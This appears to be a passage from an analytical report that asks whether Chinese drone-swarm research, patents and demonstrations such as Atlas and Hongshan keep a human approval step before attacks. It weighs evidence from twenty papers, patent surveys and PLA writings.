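But a target list marked as given may still have been chosen by a person. *Survey on Collaborative Task Assignment for Heterogeneous UAVs* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier model by Shima and Schumacher in which two drones track a moving target from different angles while a third attacks it. "Human supervisors or external agents" designate the targets. The equations number the targets from 1 up to the total but don't include the supervisors, so someone who saw only the equations would mark the target list as given.

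The pattern for target values is weaker. Seven of the 12 papers that mention values take them as given, but that is only about a third of all 20 papers. Some formulas also spread a target's importance over several terms. Jiang and colleagues, for example, give a weight to each resource that a task needs. If a task needs far more attack resources than anything else, a higher weight on those resources gives priority to the drones that carry the most. They explain what the weights do, but not who would set them on a mission.

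Programs compute the pairing in every paper, and in 19 of them they do so alone. In the one exception, by Zhang Jiandong and colleagues, a pilot chooses among pairings that the program has prepared. This result is weak evidence about Chinese research as a whole, because the comparison covers only papers about assignment algorithms.

In eleven papers, a program can change the assignment in flight, but in only five of them can the swarm find new targets. These five are the contract net by Qin and colleagues, HG-STR, the two search-and-attack designs and the boundary defence. None of the five papers describes a human decision before new targets enter the assignment. The other 15 papers do not show a swarm adding targets, although Zhang Jiandong and colleagues name the appearance of a new enemy as a reason to reassign. It would therefore be wrong to say that Chinese designs in general let swarms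 add their own targets. This result also depends on the choice of papers, which excludes the reconnaissance contract net for ship-launched drones, where new targets come from outside the swarm.

The papers omit approval more often than any other decision, and 19 of the 20 never mention it. The exception is the paper by Zhang Jiandong and colleagues, which concerns crewed fighters and is an exception only if the pilot's choice of a plan counts as approval. The other seven papers without an asterisk describe a procedure from inputs to assignment with no approval step. The 12 rows with an asterisk are weaker evidence, since an abstract has little room for command arrangements.

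Some models do require a check before an attack, but only as a matter of timing. In one that Li and colleagues present, a drone has to classify a target before any drone attacks it, and another check follows the attack:

t_C ≤ t_A ≤ t_V

t_C, t_A and t_V are the times of classification, attack and verification. If one drone classifies the target after 100 seconds and another attacks it after 120, the plan satisfies the constraint regardless of what the first drone found.

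### Patents and the four coordination models

Patent surveys cover more inventions than this comparison, but in much less detail. In October 2023, the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research centre of the US Air Force, published a survey by Stewart of Chinese patents on drone swarms. It found 493 records covering 270 unique inventions, since one invention can have several records, such as one for the application and another for the granted patent. Applicants from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and defence-aligned organisations had 25 inventions concerning task allocation, only three of which came from the PLA itself.

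Coordination by consensus was the most common form in Stewart's survey. It is one of four models that Scharre distinguishes in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015).

| Model | How the drones coordinate | Communication | Similar designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | A central planner collects information and gives each drone its task | High bandwidth | Most heuristic searches |
| Hierarchical | Squad-level controllers direct drones and take orders from higher levels | High bandwidth | Contract nets with group leaders |
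| Consensus | Drones exchange messages and settle on a solution by voting or auction | Low bandwidth may be enough | Price auctions without a central price list, CBBA |
| Emergent | Each drone reacts to the others, as birds do in a flock | No direct messages needed | Threshold-response methods |

A swarm can combine these models or switch between them, for instance by using a central planner until its radio links deteriorate. Scharre treats human control separately. A commander could write a detailed plan, set a broad task such as finding enemy targets, or change the swarm's goals during the mission. Several people could also share the work, with one monitoring the drones' condition and another approving the use of force. Drones that coordinate by consensus could operate under any of these arrangements, so the popularity of consensus in the patents does not show what role people play.

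Stewart's survey used a single search phrase, so its figures could leave out inventors who wrote of clusters, formations or multi-UAV systems instead of swarms. The survey ended in March 2023, before the coalition-game patent that Jiang co-invented. Many inventions from 2022 were probably still unpublished then, because patent offices may take 18 months to publish an application. Stewart also did not check whether the patents were valid. Even a valid patent does not show that an invention works in flight or that the PLA wants it.

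Newer patent counts differ widely on China's position. BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons* cites *Wall Street Journal* data showing that Chinese military researchers have filed for more than 930 swarm-intelligence patents since 2022, compared with 60 by US engineers. *Drone Swarm Coordination Technology Landscape 2026* (2026), from PatSnap, a company that sells patent-search software, covers just over 80 records, about 35 from South Korea and about 25 from China. PatSnap warns that its set comes from targeted searches and does not represent the whole industry. The difference between Stewart's 270 and BGR's 930 does not measure growth, because Stewart's figure covers unique inventions on drone swarms, while BGR's covers filings in the broader field of swarm intelligence.

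Task allocation is the largest group in PatSnap's set of patents, with about 20 records from all countries. In a 2024 filing by the National University of Defense Technology, drones reach agreement locally instead of across the whole swarm, so they send fewer messages. In 2025, a research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group filed a coalition method that needs little exchange of information. As PatSnap describes them, both inventions concern how drones are paired with tasks. The system in a 2025 filing by the power company Huaneng Lancang River Hydropower also works out the tasks themselves. An operator gives a spoken or written instruction, a language model breaks it down into interdependent tasks, and the system forms groups of drones to suit them.

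### Limits of the sample

Twenty papers are too few to give reliable percentages for the field, since Liu and colleagues alone collected 463 worldwide. Even if the 19 papers without a human approval step were a random sample, a sizeable minority of other papers could still have one. If 15 percent of all papers modelled approval, about one in twenty random samples of 19 would contain none of them.

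The sample is also far from random. Researchers from Northwestern Polytechnical University wrote or co-wrote at least five of the 20 papers. Zhang Dong co-wrote two of these and Zhang Jiandong another two, so the rows are not independent. If one team habitually leaves command arrangements out of its papers, the omission counts more than once.

Selecting papers by subject can also skew a comparison. A search for "attack" or "strike" would probably miss the disaster-relief contract net by Zhang and colleagues, although the same bidding method could assign attacks. This comparison omits that paper too. A search for "human-machine teaming" would find many more papers with a pilot or supervisor, making human involvement look more common.

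The sample also contains only public work. Armed forces have reason to keep target lists, approval rules and real mission software secret, and researchers on such systems may publish only the algorithm. Papers on command systems may cover approval without describing any assignment method. The table therefore cannot show how often the PLA requires an officer's consent, or whether it uses any of these 20 designs.

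## Whether a model without a human means a weapon without one

Some readers infer from the missing approval step that the weapons will have none either. Set out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many published Chinese models contain no human step after launch.
2. A model shows how its authors expect armed forces to use the weapon.
3. Therefore, China is designing swarms that assign their own targets.

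Milder versions of this reasoning are common. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), Seth Hosford calls data from China's civilian drone companies and research institutes a "treasure trove" for understanding the Communist Party's vision of military technology. Hosford's claim that this technology may later reach the military is fairly safe, but using it to conclude how officers would control a weapon requires the second premise.

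The first premise is true of the papers compared, since 19 of the 20 never mention approval. But nine of the 20 describe no changes during flight, by a person or a program, so they show little about what happens after launch.

Swarms that "assign their own targets" might only divide up targets an officer has listed, or they might also attack targets no person has seen. The drones can find new targets in only five of the 20 papers.

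### How much an omission reveals

The second premise depends on how often researchers leave out an approval step that the finished weapon will have. Suppose an analyst thinks a swarm is equally likely to need an officer's approval or not, and that researchers never include the step for a swarm that won't need it. If they also omit it for 90 percent of the swarms that will need it, a paper without the step raises the probability that the swarm won't need approval from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. If they omit it for 30 percent, the probability rises to about 77 percent.

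If all nineteen papers leave people out of their models by convention, they provide little more evidence than one paper would. The argument therefore depends on whether Chinese researchers leave people out because of how they expect the weapon to work, or because papers of this type usually do.

### Reasons to read the models literally

Some researchers present independence from people on the ground as an advantage. Zhou, Zhang and Tang (2023) write in *Overview on Task Allocation Methods for Cooperative Multi-target Attack*, a paper from a 2021 conference, that drones "dominated by ground commanders" will struggle to attack several moving targets in an uncertain battle. They conclude that autonomous attack technology is necessary. Two of the three work at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University.

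However, "dominated by ground commanders" could mean only remote piloting. A pilot who steers a drone by radio may react too slowly even if an officer has chosen every target. Zhou and colleagues describe drones that gather information about targets from satellites, other aircraft or their own sensors, and then allocate tasks among "the targets to be attacked". They don't explain who decides which targets belong in that group.

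Speed also suggests a weapon without a human, since a designer who works to cut a decision to a few milliseconds, as with HG-STR, probably doesn't expect an officer to check each one. But fast computing can also give a person more time. If drones have to leave within 60 seconds of a discovery, a program that takes 50 seconds to pair them with targets leaves an officer 10 seconds to review the result, while one that takes a thousandth of a second leaves nearly the whole minute.

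Designs that let drones keep operating after losing radio contact are stronger evidence that a weapon may work without a human. *China reveals 200-strong drone swarm*, published by 3DTested, relays a report by the state broadcaster CCTV on a swarm from the National University of Defense Technology. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that the drones work together through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". An anti-jamming algorithm is supposed to keep them operating without contact from an operator. According to OODA Loop's *1 soldier, 200 drones*, CCTV also reported that such drones could use autonomous algorithms to divide tasks, and could scout and strike several targets at once.

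Nobody can approve an attack by drones once they have lost their link, but a person may have chosen the targets beforehand, as with an ordinary cruise missile, which gets no further approval after launch. Neither account of the broadcast covers whether a swarm without a link may attack only targets that an officer approved earlier.

### What optimisation papers leave out

Researchers usually leave out of an optimisation model anything they are not optimising. They rarely model the crews who fuel and arm the drones, though the drones still need those crews, so the lack of a human operator in a model does not show that the weapon would operate without one. Zhou and colleagues point out that a mission planning system has many parts and that most researchers have studied only task allocation and flight paths.

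This only partly explains why humans aren't mentioned. Zhou and colleagues also recommend research on other parts of the system, including tactical decisions and threat assessment. An officer would be most likely to have a role in these parts, but the overview doesn't mention one.

American and European work on the same algorithms has similar gaps. The consensus-based bundle algorithm, developed by Choi, Brunet and How at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has no step for human approval. The method used by Ahuja and colleagues, in the United States, takes target values as inputs and ends once it produces an assignment. Pytlak and colleagues, in Poland, place target selection before the calculation begins.

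Shima and Schumacher's model, which leaves the human supervisors out of its equations, is an even better example because Schumacher worked at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

Four examples are too few to show how often Western researchers omit people from their models. The comparison is also weak because an American model without a person could itself describe an autonomous weapon. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every attack.

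A planning model can leave out the people who control the aircraft. Zhou and colleagues cite work by the US Air Force Research Laboratory on planning reconnaissance missions for the Predator and the Global Hawk. It uses the vehicle-routing problem, which looks for the best routes for a fleet that has to visit a set of places. The standard version of that problem has no variable for a crew, yet a crew on the ground flew every Predator and decided when to fire its missiles.

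### Adding approval around an algorithm

A designer can add approval to the weapon-target assignment problem with one constraint:

x_ij ≤ a_j

Here x_ij is the decision variable from the original problem, and a_j equals 1 if an officer has approved target j and 0 if not. When a_j is 0, no drone can go to that target. The rest of the program stays the same, so there is no technical obstacle to including an approval step in the weapon, even if the paper has none.

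But adding the constraint without changing anything else can waste drones. In the example of three drones and two targets worth 10 and 6, suppose the officer has approved only the second target so far. The standard problem assigns every drone to a target, so all three would attack that target. If the officer then approved the first target, no drone would be left for it, and the expected surviving value would be 10 + 0.75 = 10.75.

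A program designed to allow for a later decision could send one drone to the second target and hold back two. If the officer approved the first target, the two drones would attack it and the expected surviving value would fall to 5.5. If the officer refused, they could still join the attack on the second target, and the expected surviving value would be 10.75, as before. Waiting would use only time and fuel.

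Researchers who expected officers to approve targets one at a time would have a practical reason to include the delay in their models, just as they include time windows and radio range. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that they did not expect this kind of approval. They would have no such reason if an officer approved the whole list before launch, because the program would then have no approvals to wait for.

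If human approval is a setting separate from the assignment algorithm, a commander can turn it off without changing the algorithm. A swarm that needs an officer's consent to attack in an exercise could then attack without it in a war.

### Command culture and the *PLA Daily* articles

Another objection is that the PLA's leaders may not want to let software choose targets, since they may not trust even their officers to do so. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, finds that Chinese military doctrine prescribes mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it, but that Xi Jinping's concentration of power and insistence on Party discipline run counter to it. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (2026) describes the same conflict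 between some PLA researchers, who favour mission command, and Beijing's preference for central political control.

In November 2026, news reports suggested that this attitude might be changing. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) draws on a 20 November *South China Morning Post* article about a series in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper. The series had run at least four pieces on the subject since 30 July, and DroneXL gives details of three.

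| Date in *PLA Daily* | Argument | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Mission command is the "basic mode of distributed operations" | Dispersed units that have no current orders |
| 18 October | Seeking approval "level by level" makes forces "miss opportunities"; a unit's authority should widen under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards | Frontline units |
| 2 November | Ukraine's Delta software lets troops strike within their assigned area without asking again, if they already have the authority | Ukrainian frontline units |

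In all three, the authority goes to soldiers and their commanders, so the series is not evidence that the PLA wants drones to choose targets. The October commentary, by Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin, also keeps strategic and campaign-level operations under central command. The November article, by Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute, describes another country's army and ran on the paper's foreign-military page.

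The reasoning could still apply to machines. Xu and Feng write that time has become scarcer than firepower, which is also a common argument for autonomous weapons. If software replaced the Ukrainian troops in their example, it would attack any suitable target in an area with permission given earlier. This is the clearest case of an autonomous weapon, but DroneXL does not report that Xu and Feng proposed it.

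An earlier *PLA Daily* article on AI, as summarised in The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), said that the PLA prefers humans to plan and AI to execute, with some human oversight. A swarm that divides up an officer's target list would fit that arrangement. A swarm that searches an area for a class of target might also fit, if choosing the area and the class counts as planning.

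Central control may even make automation more attractive. *The PLA and Mission Command* describes an army whose leaders and soldiers must increasingly follow central orders and "depend on automated decisionmaking". Party leaders who distrust initiative in the ranks could prefer a program, which applies headquarters' rules as written, to a junior officer, who may interpret them. So their distrust is weak evidence that a person will approve each attack.

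### What PLA authors write about swarms

*PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a study for the American research organisation CNA, is the most detailed recent survey of these writings. It draws on military and technical journals and state media, mainly from 2020 to 2024. These sources contain much more about what swarms could do, especially in an invasion or blockade of Taiwan, than about who would choose the targets.

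Senior Colonel Wu Minwen, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, makes the clearest statement about handing work to machines. He lists "algorithmization" as one of three advantages of swarms, meaning that algorithms and microprocessors process large amounts of information. He says this gives a swarm abilities beyond those of a human operator. He also warns that an enemy might decipher the algorithms, and proposes better encryption. Processing information could include recognising targets, but Wu's example is American software that helps drones stay in the air longer.

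Other articles keep a command post at the centre. A 2022 article by Yue Lijun, Wang Fan and Zhao Chaoxian describes a command ship that directs helicopters, drones and uncrewed boats during a landing. The ship combines data from the drones and boats into one picture. A 2020 article from the National University of Defense Technology says swarms could report small changes in the enemy's situation to a command post to support its decisions, pass target information to long-range weapons, and strike hidden strongholds themselves.

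A command post that receives all the data is well placed to approve targets, but it could also run software that picks them. Ditter's examples do not show which of these uses the Chinese authors intend. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) notes that the PLA has discussed since at least 2020 how AI could let a single command node coordinate dozens of drones. The aim of having fewer people control more drones does not determine which decisions those people would make.

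### The Atlas demonstration

Finished systems are better evidence of intentions than papers, although the public sees them mostly in promotional material. On 25 March 2026, state television showed what it called the first full demonstration of the Atlas drone swarm system. Atlas consists of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. The launch vehicle carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds. It bears the logo of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC).

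According to CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the system scouted a test range with three similar-looking targets, "autonomously identified" the command vehicle among them and launched drones that hit it. The engineer Zhang Wei told viewers that the swarm had identified the vehicle and added, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike."

Taken literally, this means software picked out the object to attack. But someone presumably told the system beforehand to look for a command vehicle rather than one of the other two targets. An operator could also have confirmed the target before the strike. The footage shows an operator at work, but CCTV doesn't mention a confirmation. By contrast, news coverage of a pack of Chinese ground robots reported that they could identify and target objects on their own but needed human confirmation before a strike.

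A system called "autonomous" can also operate within limits that people set in advance. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed its own target but relied on a map a person had drawn.

The Atlas demonstration proves little about target recognition. A system choosing at random among the three targets would have been right a third of the time, and state television had no reason to broadcast a failure. The demonstration also involved no target assignment in the usual sense, because the drones had only one target to attack.

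CETC has made broader claims in writing. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports on a September article by the company's Intelligent Technology Research Institute. The institute claims that China has "fully mastered" dynamic task allocation for large swarms of fixed-wing drones, and that swarms can autonomously screen targets and see through camouflage. CETC sells products in this field, so these claims are partly advertising. Still, the company admits that small targets in cluttered surroundings remain difficult and complains that the industry overemphasizes hype. In Liang's account, the institute doesn't specify who approves an attack.

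CCTV adds that one operator can control up to 96 Atlas drones. If the operator spent ten seconds approving each drone's attack, approving all 96 would take 16 minutes. If the drones were attacking eight targets and the operator approved each target instead, it would take 80 seconds. So a person probably doesn't decide every pairing of drone and target, but could still approve every target. The aim of having one operator control many drones isn't unique to China. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes swarms as technology that lets a single operator control several platforms.

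Zhang has also told CCTV that developers want "coordination without communication", so that drones can complete a mission together without any signals. If such drones found a target after they stopped sending signals, an operator could not confirm it.

### The Hongshan system

Hongshan is mission management software whose maker belongs to the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. The original version appeared at the 2024 Zhuhai airshow with coordinated drone flights. An upgrade is due at the 2026 show, from 7 to 13 December. Liang (2026), in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, relays the announcement from *China Space News*.

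The upgraded system is supposed to combine reconnaissance data, simulate the battle, generate strike plans with AI and assess the results. It takes into account mission objectives, which people presumably set. A strike plan would normally include targets and the weapons assigned to them, so the software may well propose the targets and pair them with weapons. The announcement doesn't specify whether anyone has to accept the plan.

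At the show, a control centre in Zhuhai will send commands to a base in Inner Mongolia about 2,600 kilometres away. This suggests that people, or at least a central computer, stay in charge. But Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the *Global Times* that the remote end also needs to make autonomous decisions to compensate for satellite delays.

That argument applies more to flying than to choosing targets. A signal relayed through a geostationary satellite, some 36,000 kilometres up, takes only about a quarter of a second to arrive. A question and its answer therefore take about half a second, which is too long for two drones about to collide but hardly matters to an officer who needs ten seconds to look at a target. Jamming is a much better reason to let drones decide on their own, because it can cut the link altogether.

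The company also advertises "effective control and traceability". Tracing a decision afterwards would help investigators, but it does not replace approval beforehand. The announcement describes the complete operational process as a "closed-loop simulation", so the show will offer limited evidence.

| | Atlas | Hongshan |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target | The swarm "autonomously identified" it; no word on who chose the type of target | Not stated; AI generates strike plans |
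| Who divides the targets | Not shown, but CETC claims mastery of dynamic task allocation for swarms in general | Not stated; platforms form operational groups autonomously |
| Who approves the attack | Not stated | Not stated; commands come from a control centre |
| Kind of evidence | Staged demonstration on state television | Maker's announcement before a trade show |

The public claims fit the weaker reading of the conclusion, in which software divides the targets among the drones. They also suggest that Chinese developers want software to recognise targets, which would be a step towards the stronger reading. But neither maker says that a swarm may attack a target it has recognised without first getting a person's consent. China's narrow definition of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons at the UN would allow it to build such a swarm, at least if people could still switch the swarm off. A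 demonstration in which the operator rejected a target the drones had found, and the drones then didn't attack it, would be better evidence of human control than anything either maker has shown.
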